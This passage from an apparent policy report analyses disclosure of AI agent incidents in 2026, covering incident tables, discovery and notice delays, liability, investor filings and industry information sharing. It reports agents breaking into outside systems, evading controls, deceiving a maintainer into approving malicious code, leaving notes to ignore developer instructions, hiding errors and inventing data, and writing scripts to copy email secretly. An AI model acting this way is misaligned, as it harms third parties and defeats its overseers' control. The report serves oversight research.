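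OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported more bluntly that the company had missed the signs and failed to act on them.

### Fourteen incidents and who made them public

The table covers incidents in which agents entered, misused or tried to enter systems belonging to others. Many of the dates come from the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) and from the companies' own reports. All dates are in 2026, and a dash marks a missing date.

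| Incident | Happened | Discovery | Notice to those affected | Public | First to make it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 enters a third party's system | January | August | – | September | Anthropic |
| Three Claude models break into three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Google's Gemini breaks into three companies | May | – | – | 18 September | Google, after a Wall Street Journal inquiry |
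| Agents, possibly OpenAI's, try to break into Library and Archives Canada | 28 May, 9 June | – | 28 September | 28 September | Transluce |
| An OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | August | 10 September | 24 September | Australia's prime minister |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July | Hugging Face |
| Claude sends a false murder tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | Anthropic |
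| Claude Mythos 5 acts without permission on the live internet during a British government test | Summer | – | – | 4 August | UK AI Security Institute |
| Meta's Muse breaks into another company | – | – | – | 5 August | Meta |
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki forum | – | – | – | Early September | Reuters |
| OpenAI agents use US financial regulator and census sites in unexpected ways | – | – | – | 25 September | OpenAI |
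| Agents, apparently OpenAI's, try to break into a US Education Department site | – | – | – | 25 September | Transluce |
| Claude files 20 visa forms on a live State Department site | May, August | – | 8 October | 9 October | Anthropic |
| Agents probe the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation | 20 October | – | – | 16 November | Epoch AI and the researchers running the agents |

Some of these entries are uncertain. Transluce, a research laboratory that evaluates AI, could not confidently link the Canadian attempts to OpenAI, although they resembled activity it had already attributed to the company's agents. In the Epoch AI case, Trajectory Labs, the research company running the agents, identified them as Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Epoch AI could not confirm this independently, according to andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian summary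 of the two organisations' accounts.

Reports also disagree about the dates of the visa forms. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates 19 of them to August 2025, but HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates one to May 2026 and 19 to August 2026. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) also gives May and August, so 2026 is more likely.

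Developers were the first to disclose six of the 14 incidents. Of the other eight, three became public through the affected organisation or its government, two through journalists, two through Transluce and one through a government tester. I count Google's case as one of the journalists' two because the company confirmed it only after a reporter asked.

The count is small, and it depends on how the cases are grouped, because Anthropic's three break-ins share one row, as do Google's. It also leaves out incidents inside a developer's own systems, which outsiders could hardly have discovered. The true total is far larger. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) relays an Axios report that OpenAI and other companies had recorded tens of thousands of incidents, most of them not known to have caused real-world harm.

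Public disclosure by one company often led to discoveries at others. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic found that three models had broken into three organisations. A week later Meta disclosed a break-in. The contractor running the tests said it involved a fault Anthropic had already described. OpenAI found the Medicare case in a review it began after the Hugging Face breach.

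Victims were much less reliable at detecting incidents. Anthropic could initially reach only two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Hugging Face was unusual in catching the intruders itself.

### How long the delays were

A developer can be slow to find an incident and slow to report it. Four cases have enough dates to measure these delays separately. Where a source gives only a month, the table shows the shortest and longest possible delay.

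| Incident | From event to discovery | From discovery to notice | From event to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three organisations (earliest run, April) | 85–114 days | 3 days | 88–117 days |
| Medicare portal | 44–74 days | 10–40 days | 84 days |
| Hugging Face | 9 days | Same day | 9 days |
| Philadelphia police | 72 days | 9 days | 81 days |

The Medicare figure, for example, is 12 days in June, 31 in July, 31 in August and 10 in September.

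In all four cases the developer took longer to find the incident than to report it. The records existed, but nobody had looked at them closely enough. Anthropic acknowledged that monitoring the logs in real time and reading the transcripts more thoroughly would have exposed its problem sooner. Its large review still missed a batch of transcripts. According to SecurityWeek, the company found them in August while preparing material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, and discovered the January break-in among them.

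The reporting delays were shorter but harder to excuse. OpenAI knew about the Medicare access for at least ten days before telling the Australian government, which it did by writing to a public mailbox. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency* quotes Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, admitting that it should have been much faster. He said the review had involved sifting 50 petabytes of data. That volume helps explain why OpenAI found the access only in August, but not why it waited until September to tell anyone.

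Hoefer notes that the Philadelphia police criticised a delay of roughly two months. Their spam filter had caught the false tip, so no detective wasted time on it.

Google's case is the hardest to judge because no published date shows when the company found out about the May break-ins. Google confirmed them in September, 110 to 140 days after they happened. It may have known for months or found out shortly before the newspaper asked.

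### What the published accounts contain

OpenAI and Anthropic published the two most detailed accounts.

| | OpenAI on Hugging Face | Anthropic on the three organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Unknown flaws in the software server, impossible test tasks, and messages between agents that drew them away from their goal | Test machines connected to the internet by mistake, and a prompt telling the model they were not |
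| Model behaviour | Agents got round controls, shared login details and built on one another's work | Models used basic methods; one carried on after recognising a real target, and one stopped |
| Not published | The name of another affected organisation | The organisations' names and most of the transcripts |
| Outside review | METR and Redwood Research, for 7–13 July | METR, under discussion in July and later under way |

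OpenAI described its agents' behaviour as misaligned, meaning it departed from what the company intended. Anthropic considered its own incidents closer to an operational failure. Its models had instructions to break into a target and believed, "arguably reasonably" in the company's words, that everything they encountered was part of a simulation.

The details only partly fit that explanation. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company with the same name as its fictional target. In all four runs, its written reasoning showed that it eventually recognised the company as real, but it never stopped for that reason. Claude Mythos 5 wrote that publishing malicious software would be wrong if the internet were real, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. The software ran on 15 real systems. A third model, which Anthropic used only for research, stopped once it concluded that its target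 was real.

Anthropic found this pattern consistent with newer models behaving better, but warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, provided a stronger test of the explanation when it reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so a faulty connection could not have been the cause. According to Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*, the institute recorded 19 actions in which models used deception to get results, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

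On 23 October Anthropic published its own review of what appears to be the same testing. The Associated Press reports that the model invented identities to pressure a software maintainer into approving malicious code. The company found it very difficult to dissuade the model from the attack, even after telling it that it was dealing with real people. This weakens the case that false beliefs explain the break-ins, though Anthropic reported that its newer models were less likely to behave this way.

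Outside review has so far been narrow. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, wrote 91 pages on the Hugging Face breach, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The warnings in May, June and early July fall outside that period, so the public account of how staff handled them comes only from OpenAI.

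The companies also revised what they had published. OpenAI's first announcement credited its security team with discovering the activity and did not mention the earlier alerts. It also described one of the models as "pre-release", but a week later the company explained that it had never meant to release that model. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a commentary on a personal blog, defends such revisions, arguing that a dated correction, unlike a silent change, preserves what people knew at the time. OpenAI took 36 days to publish the earlier alerts, compared with the six years the IAEA's advisers took to correct the account of Chernobyl that the Soviet delegation had given them.

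### OpenAI's disclosure targets

On 16 September OpenAI published six more incidents, the oldest from the previous October, and a procedure for handling future ones (Fried and Sabin 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In one case a model in training tried to hide its mistakes and invent missing data. In another, OpenAI found 27 notes that an unreleased model had written to itself, telling it to ignore its developers' instructions.

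Under the procedure, any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams assign it to one of three tracks:

| Track | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Six business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Longer, with no figure |

If there are no public holidays, six business days take eight to ten calendar days, and 12 take 16 to 18. OpenAI may publish a first notice before an investigation ends, and it may delay details for security or legal reasons or to give others time to fix a flaw. An employee whose request for disclosure is refused can take the matter to senior leaders. Bert Dunn's warning at Babcock & Wilcox stalled while departments waited for one another, and a fixed time target and a way to take the matter to senior leaders might have ended the delay.

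However, the fixed targets probably do not cover the cases that matter most to outsiders. Complex cases that involve third parties will generally go on the slower track, and the Hugging Face and Medicare cases probably would have too. The targets also do not shorten the time before anyone notices an incident, which was the longer part of the delay in every case with full dates.

OpenAI wrote to the Australian government about the Medicare incident six days before it announced the procedure. The six incidents it published did not include this one, and the public learned of it from Prime Minister Anthony Albanese on 24 September. Lehane later explained that OpenAI lets affected organisations decide whether to be named and otherwise publishes a general account. That is a reasonable courtesy to victims, but it can delay lessons that other organisations could use.

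In October the government of Singapore asked AI companies to share details of incidents immediately. Lehane of OpenAI promised to alert those affected as soon as the company was confident that something had happened, but he did not commit to a deadline. He pointed out that some governments want a thorough analysis and others want to know at once. A developer can do both, as OpenAI did in July when it published preliminary findings within a day and corrected them later.

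### Repairs and what happened after them

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face breach was extensive. On 20 July it blocked the hacking test and cut off most of the research environment's access to outside networks. By 23 July it had reported that all work involving the family of models behind the breach had stopped, though on 29 July it found and shut down one more version. The August report set out longer-term repairs:

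- several independent barriers, so that one flaw could not open the whole environment;
- automated attacks on OpenAI's own defences to find weaknesses;
- monitoring of the reasoning that models write as they work;
- training that targets the behaviour itself; and
- a central process for responding to incidents.

*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, objects that OpenAI describes some of this as reducing misalignment when it may only suppress its symptoms. If the objection is right, better barriers would still prevent break-ins, but the models would keep looking for ways around them.

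Problems continued after the repairs. On 28 September, OpenAI delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of concerns about unauthorised behaviour. On 18 November, Hindustan Times reported, the company disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts a few weeks earlier to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran the scripts, and no email went out.

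OpenAI suspected that the behaviour came from training meant to make its models resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read. If so, a safety measure had produced a new kind of unsafe behaviour, and stronger barriers around the tests would not have prevented it.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day its review began. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also paused some training and kept outside testers from running such tests on unreleased models for a time. The company was worried about hacking tests, but the visa forms came from a different kind of test, in which a model had to fill in a practice version of a government form. When the practice version failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that.

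If the 2026 dates are right, 19 of the 20 forms were submitted after Anthropic announced its three break-ins. In October the company cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. HuffPost Greece quotes it as saying that it had previously done this only for some high-risk and cybersecurity tests. Those earlier restrictions covered the tests that resembled the last incident, much as OpenAI had fixed the holes its agents had already used.

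### Is AI development normalising deviance?

Diane Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* launch also gave safety research the phrase "normalisation of deviance". It describes how an organisation gradually comes to accept a practice that breaks its own safety standards, because each time nothing terrible happens. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies are drifting in this way. They compare them with NASA before *Challenger*, the nuclear industry before Three Mile Island and Boeing before two crashes of its 737 MAX airliner, and identify four mechanisms:

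1. Pressure to produce shifts the burden of proof onto those who urge caution.
2. Past success creates false assurance.
3. The division of work keeps safety information from those with authority, which is Vaughan's structural secrecy.
4. Overseers lose their independence from the companies they oversee.

They cite the Hugging Face breach as evidence that the danger is no longer hypothetical.

The best support for their argument is the decision of 27 June, when on-call staff let the test continue even though they knew that agents had set up an unauthorised way of communicating and were using the software server to reach other systems. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* adds that the models had probed their surroundings more and more often during training, and that this "was not that hidden".

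But one decision does not show a gradual change in what OpenAI's staff considered acceptable. NASA's managers had tolerated damaged seals for years, whereas at OpenAI about two months passed between the first attempt to break out and the breach. When staff discovered on 5 July that agents controlled the server, they took it offline. The leaders who could have stopped the tests did not understand what the agents were doing. This looks more like structural secrecy than the acceptance of a known danger.

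There is little direct evidence about pressure to produce. The tests resumed one day after the repairs, but the August report does not explain why they resumed so soon. OpenAI wrote in July that its new controls would slow its research, which shows that it was willing to accept some delay once the damage was public. The evidence on oversight is mixed. OpenAI set the limits of the METR and Redwood review, but the British testers published a case that embarrassed two developers.

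Barkett and colleagues chose disasters with thorough records, and they say that these show how organisations drift but not how often drift ends in failure. Companies that tolerated small deviations and never had a disaster would not appear in such a sample.

The large number of incidents could itself make people complacent, because staff who see several reports a day may find it harder to treat each as a warning. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, counted 11.3 incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. Some of the rise may reflect greater attention after the Hugging Face incident.

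Barkett and colleagues doubt that new rules alone would help, because organisations can drift while following every rule. They propose giving safety staff the power to halt a release, requiring written answers to safety objections, and funding outside evaluators independently of the developers. Independent funding would have helped in July, because an evaluator that OpenAI had not commissioned could have asked why staff let the test run on 27 June and restarted it on 7 July.

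OpenAI's conduct since then is some evidence against normalisation. In November it published the case of the email scripts even though the agent had never run them, and a company that had come to accept such behaviour would have had little reason to report it.

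## Liability, trade secrets and contracts as reasons for silence

AI developers had commercial reasons to be careful about discussing the incidents of 2026, although no ministry stopped them. An honest account of an incident can reveal a company's methods, break a contract, alarm investors or help someone sue.

### A written record can prove harm in court

Sean McGregor founded the AI Incident Database so that AI companies could learn from failures as airlines and nuclear plants do. He expected companies and governments to contribute their own incidents. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026), he writes that after eight years this has not happened as he hoped. He attributes the companies' reluctance to tort law, which lets people sue for compensation when someone harms them.

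A person suing a company must show that they were harmed and, usually, that the company's carelessness or a defect in its product caused the harm. In the United States they can demand the company's internal documents before trial, a process called discovery. A good incident report describes the harm, traces its cause and explains what would have prevented it, which is most of what the person suing has to prove. McGregor concludes that the companies best able to understand AI failures are also the most reluctant to document them, and he thinks the danger to them is growing. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits awaiting the outcome. OpenAI faces a growing number of product-liability suits.

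Nobody can sue over harm that did not happen, but if the same fault injures someone later, the report of the near miss shows that the company knew about it, and a jury may award punitive damages. OpenAI has such records from 27 June, when staff let the hacking test continue. A company that fixes the fault has much less to fear from these records, so companies that found a fault and left it have the most legal reason to stay silent.

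American law already limits the use of some safety information in lawsuits. The Federal Rules of Evidence stop people from using a later repair to prove that a company was negligent, although courts have often admitted the investigation that led to the repair. Congress went further in aviation and barred the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports from lawsuits for damages. No comparable federal rule covers reports on AI incidents.

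McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability. This could make each company's products safer. But an engineer who receives only the requirement is like Chernobyl's operators, who had a limit of 15 rods and did not know what it protected them from. Other developers would not receive the requirement or the reason for it.

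His explanation comes from long experience with companies, and he offers no data to test it. Liability alone can't determine whether a company stays silent, since OpenAI and Anthropic both published detailed accounts of break-ins while subject to the same courts. Liability can also force disclosure, because documents produced in discovery may become public at trial.

### Trade secrets and customers

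A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Publishing it ends the legal protection. An AI developer's trade secrets may include its training tasks, test designs and monitoring methods, and an incident report may need to mention some of them. To explain the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had to describe impossible test tasks and the server that supplied its agents with software.

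A developer can usually share the lessons of an incident without revealing trade secrets. Other companies needed to know that Anthropic's models attacked real organisations after being wrongly told in a prompt that they were offline, but they didn't need the code for the test. However, only the developer knows what it has left out. Anthropic withheld most of the transcripts from its July disclosure, and readers can't tell how far this protected its methods, the affected organisations or its reputation.

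Businesses that buy access to a model often insist on a contract that keeps their data confidential. If an agent deletes a customer's files, the developer may need that customer's consent to describe what happened, and the customer may not want its own clients to hear about it.

### What staff may say

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreements forbade departing employees from ever criticising the company or mentioning that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity and that he had not known about the provision. Within a week the company told former staff that it would not cancel their equity, and released them from the promise not to criticise it unless the promise was mutual. It later published a policy on raising concerns that recognises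 employees' right to go to government agencies, though ordinary confidentiality agreements still bind them.

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has barred developers from using such contracts to silence employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and from punishing those employees for reporting. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

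Few near misses would meet the catastrophic test, so an employee reporting one would probably have to argue that the company had broken the act, for example by failing to report an incident. Engineers outside the safety teams have less protection, but California's general whistleblower law covers any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the government. A 2016 federal law also lets people disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation. The European Union has extended its whistleblower rules, which also cover contractors, to breaches of its AI Act.

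These laws protect reports to officials, but none gives an engineer at one developer a right to warn an engineer at another. The director of the Leningrad station forbade that kind of conversation when Borets asked to see the shift log.

### What evaluators may see and publish

Outside evaluators need a developer's permission to test its unreleased models or read its logs, and they usually sign a confidentiality agreement to get it. METR said in its August 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had required review and approval of the text because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. METR added that none of its other published reports had needed such approval. METR was right to disclose the condition, but readers can't know whether OpenAI's review changed anything.

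A contractor may also have a reputation to protect. Anthropic's three break-ins happened in a test environment run by Irregular, an evaluation company. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Irregular investigated in parallel with Anthropic, and neither knew the machines were connected to the internet until additional monitoring revealed it. A second investigation helps, but both companies had a stake in how the public understood the mistake.

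Researchers without a contract can publish freely but see much less. Transluce did not need OpenAI's consent to describe the attempts on Library and Archives Canada, but without the company's logs it could not say with confidence whose agents were responsible. The UK AI Security Institute was better placed to report on Mythos 5 because it ran the test itself and had its own records.

### What listed companies tell their investors

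Companies with shares on American stock markets must disclose material risks and certain material events to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, which for an uncertain event depends on its probability and size. Companies can be liable for misleading statements in these filings, so the filings are a stricter test of openness than a blog post.

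In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) measured how often AI incidents appear in companies' annual, quarterly and current reports. They selected the 1,389 incidents dated 2019 or later from the AI Incident Database as of 27 July 2026. They then removed incidents involving private, foreign or delisted companies, and those they could not confidently link to a particular company. This left 307 incidents at 21 companies. For each incident, they searched the company's reports over the following 12 months and classified the most specific passage they found.

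| Most specific passage in the filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence of it | 3 | 1.0% |
| A general warning about the same technology or type of harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Companies disclosed seven of the 307 incidents, or 2.3%, in a form that an investor could trace to the event. Most of the 278 general warnings were only loosely related to the incidents, and 84 matched both the technology and the harm.

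The seven incidents involved four companies. Zillow, a property website, reported about $304 million in charges for closing a business that bought and sold homes by algorithm. General Motors reported a $478 million adjustment for restructuring Cruise, its self-driving subsidiary. Most of the other cases surfaced through lawsuits or investigations. Near misses seldom cause a large loss or a lawsuit, so they are unlikely to appear in filings for either reason.

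The low disclosure rate is well supported. Chincholikar and Chawla read all the relevant filings for 40 randomly chosen incidents that they had classed as undisclosed, and found no disclosures they had missed. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft accounted for 238 of the 307 incidents, but removing the five companies with the most incidents still left 92.5% undisclosed. The details are less certain. A second coder disagreed about all three cases in the legal category, so the true number of disclosed incidents could be as low as five. Worse incidents were not measurably more likely to be disclosed, but with only seven disclosed cases, the test would have detected even a fivefold difference only 56% of the time.

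The study does not measure how much companies hide. The database draws on media coverage, so it misses incidents that companies kept quiet. Chincholikar and Chawla did not search press releases, company blogs or earnings calls, and they stress that an undisclosed incident may have been immaterial. They also excluded private companies, which at the time included OpenAI and Anthropic.

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, applied a more lenient test to 1,901 incidents from three databases, asking only whether a company's filings mentioned the same type of risk, before the incident or in the next report. By that standard, the filings covered about half of the incidents, and the share never covered fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But companies reported only 33 (1.7%) of the incidents themselves. This is close to the smaller study's result,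 but the two studies are not independent because they share a database and many companies.

Allmendinger and colleagues think harm gets into the filings mainly when someone can make the company pay for it. The filings covered the types of risk behind 67% of system failures, but only 2% of those behind harms to society at large, such as disinformation. They suggest an incident may also be too small to matter to a very large company. Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If a break-in cost it $20 million to put right, that would be about 0.1% of the quarter's revenue.

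A more specific disclosure rule could help. Since 2023 the SEC has required listed companies to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The rule concerns threats to a company's own systems and data, so it would cover a listed company that an AI agent broke into but may not cover the agent's developer. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the SEC define which AI incidents are material, such as systematic model failures and errors that require widespread remedies for customers. Near misses would seldom fit these examples.

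### What Anthropic told prospective investors

Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC on 1 June 2026, as the first step towards selling shares to the public. It filed the public version, *Form S-1* (2026), on 26 October. The risk section takes up 93 of the 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning* reports that Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had hacked into outside systems. In one case a model gained administrator access, changed settings and read a person's private information. Few companies in the two studies reported actual incidents in this way. But Anthropic had announced the break-ins earlier, so most of what it told investors was already public.

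The company also warned that its models' behaviour could lead to public concern, regulatory scrutiny, lawsuits or reputational harm "regardless of whether such behavior results in actual harm". Disclosing a near miss could therefore hurt the company even if the incident itself did no damage. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes another warning, that a serious incident at any developer could damage the whole industry. If so, each company has some interest in its rivals' silence as well as its own.

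International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic might be unable to insure itself against damages from a catastrophic incident. Insurers commonly want to see a company's record of incidents before they set a price, so a lack of coverage could remove another outsider with a reason to ask about that record.

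According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, citing recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests. The company maintained that its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low".

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues that Anthropic played down the danger in the filing and treated alignment problems as routine because it wanted to look like a normal company. The length of the risk section is only weak evidence against him. Investors can sue over misleading omissions in a registration statement, so companies have a reason to list every risk they can think of, and readers can't tell from a long list which risks are urgent.

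A stock market listing would also give Anthropic's staff more legal protection. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. An employee who believed the company had misled investors about an incident could report it with that protection.

### Good reasons to wait

Companies often say that early reports may be wrong, and Anthropic's experience supports this. Its first review missed the January break-in. Anthropic later explained that it had relied on AI agents to search the transcripts because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. A slower search might have found the break-in, but the three organisations already identified would have waited longer to learn that a model had been in their systems. Anthropic was right to publish first and correct the account later.

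Privacy is a good reason to withhold details. Publishing the full transcript of the case in which a model read someone's private information could expose that person a second time. The developer can remove personal details and still explain how the model gained access.

The case for delay is strongest when others can still exploit a security flaw. Other organisations may have been using the software server through which OpenAI's agents escaped, and publishing the details before its maker had fixed the flaws would have helped criminals. Security researchers therefore tell the maker privately and publish after a set period, often 90 days, whether or not a fix is ready.

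That custom is harder to apply to a model's behaviour. A developer can close a hole in a server within days, but it may not know how to stop a model from looking for holes. A developer that waited for a complete fix might never warn others. Developers can still describe the behaviour at once and withhold the technique.

### Who writes the first account

American courts can order a developer to hand over its logs, regulators can demand them, and outsiders such as Transluce can publish what they find. Nobody outside the Soviet state had such powers over the Ministry of Medium Machine Building. But people have to know that an incident happened before they can sue or ask for the right file, and until then they depend on the company at fault to disclose it.

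In October 2023 a driverless Cruise car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had already struck, and dragged her along the road. Cruise left the dragging out of its written report to the federal road-safety regulator. Within weeks California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, and the company recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute changes like this recall to pressure from regulators, courts or the press, not to the company's own disclosure.

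In November 2024, 13 months after its accident, Cruise admitted to US prosecutors that it had submitted a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Shteynberg's commission publicly doubted the ministry's explanation of the Leningrad accident only after more than 15 years.

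## Competition and what rival AI developers tell one another

A developer that explains an incident to its rivals uses its engineers' time, risks embarrassment and may help someone sue it, while the rivals get a useful lesson without taking on these burdens. Each company would like the others to share their incidents but has a reason to wait for them to go first.

### Why each company waits

The numbers in this example are invented. Four developers have each had a near miss. Telling the others costs a developer 3, and each of the other three gains 2 from hearing about it. One developer's result depends on what it does and what its rivals do:

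| | All three rivals tell | No rival tells |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tells | 3 × 2 − 3 = +3 | −3 |
| Developer stays silent | 3 × 2 = +6 | 0 |

A developer does better by 3 in both columns if it stays silent, so one that considers only its own result will do so. If all four stay silent, each gets 0, but each would have got 3 if they had all told the others.

The result can change if the same companies face the choice repeatedly. Suppose they agree to share everything, and to stop for good once they notice anyone holding back. A developer that shares gets 3 each time. One that holds back gets 6 each time until the others notice, and then nothing. If q is the chance that they notice each time, sharing is the better choice when the developer values the next round at least 1 ÷ (1 + q) as much as the present one. That is 50% if the others always notice, and 80% if they notice one time in four.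 Noticing is hard because only the rival can read the logs that record its near misses.

A shared reputation can also make it worthwhile to warn rivals. If a warning cut the developer's own expected loss from a scandal at a rival by 4, the developer would be better off by 1 if it gave the warning than if it stayed silent, whatever the others did. American nuclear utilities were in roughly this position when they founded INPO after Three Mile Island. They also mostly served separate regions, so a utility that helped another did not lose customers to it. AI developers share a reputation, as Anthropic warned its investors, but they compete for the same customers.

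An AI developer can publish its incidents to look more careful than its rivals. When Anthropic announced its three break-ins, it commended OpenAI for publishing its own report, then listed the differences between the two cases, the first being that Anthropic had found its incidents by checking its own records. This motive encourages companies to publish, but also to choose comparisons that favour them.

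Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has argued that developers already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace, according to the law firm Fladgate's monthly *AI Round-Up* (2026). That may be true of faults in a company's own models. But a developer in the example can fix its own fault without telling anyone, so its incentive to fix it doesn't help the other three.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

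Several of the largest AI developers founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information with one another. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026), a brief published on 12 May, lists six participating companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer is among them.

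The agreement covers three categories of information:

| Category | What it covers | The forum's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Flaws that may compromise a model's safety, security or intended functionality | Jailbreaks (inputs that get round a model's safeguards), poisoned training data |
| Threats | Unauthorised access to models, or manipulation of them | Possible attackers, their methods, signs of an attack |
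| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society | Help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking, model autonomy |

Companies that receive information may use it only for nine listed purposes, such as improving safeguards, monitoring or incident response plans. This makes sharing less of a competitive risk, because a rival may not use what it learns to build a better product. The forum does not explain how anyone would detect a breach of that rule.

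Little is known about how the members use the agreement. The forum reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, on 16 February 2026, that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, among other material. They had also used the agreement to prepare guidance and test data on requests that could serve either legitimate or harmful work in biology and hacking. The forum planned to try sharing with non-member developers. In May it added that the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but gave no examples or figures.

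In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found that it was unclear how the agreement was being implemented and used, and found no public evidence that xAI systematically shared such information with other companies. Confidentiality may explain part of this lack of public information, since members would be less frank if the forum published what they said. It also means that outsiders must rely on the forum's own account of whether the system works.

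### Whether a model's own misbehaviour counts

The forum's published descriptions could cover cases in which a developer's own agent breaks its limits. Offensive hacking and model autonomy are capabilities of concern, and an agent that ignores its instructions arguably has a weakness that compromises its intended functionality. But the examples are mostly of people attacking or misusing models, and none involves a model acting against its developer's wishes. Meserole (2026), the forum's director, told Congress in June that the private channel was for information about capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats.

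OpenAI could therefore probably have used the agreement to warn the other members in May or June that its agents were escaping through a software server. It is not publicly known whether it did. Anthropic, a fellow member, said it searched its old test runs because of OpenAI's public announcement of 21 July, which suggests that no earlier private warning had prompted a search. A badly configured test environment fits the categories less well, because the fault is in the computers around the model.

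The forum wants companies to share near misses, but it argued in its May brief that voluntary channels generally suit such incidents better than compulsory reports to governments. It said that if the law required too much reporting, officials could miss the serious cases among the trivial ones, and companies might share less for fear of triggering a duty to report. The forum's members would have to file those reports, so they have an interest in whether reporting is compulsory. Still, INPO's voluntary exchange produced useful warnings, though it worked alongside compulsory public reports.

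The Frontier Model Forum's approach would leave most near misses to a channel where each member has a reason to wait for the others to share first. The Forum told a workshop in May that it was not involved in mandatory incident reporting, so it does not fill the resulting gap itself.

A proposal from August 2026 is closer to the systems in aviation. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, an alliance of more than 120 technology organisations proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange for confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses. The exchange would notify affected organisations, analyse the causes jointly and publish reusable tests and guidance. No single company could control its findings.

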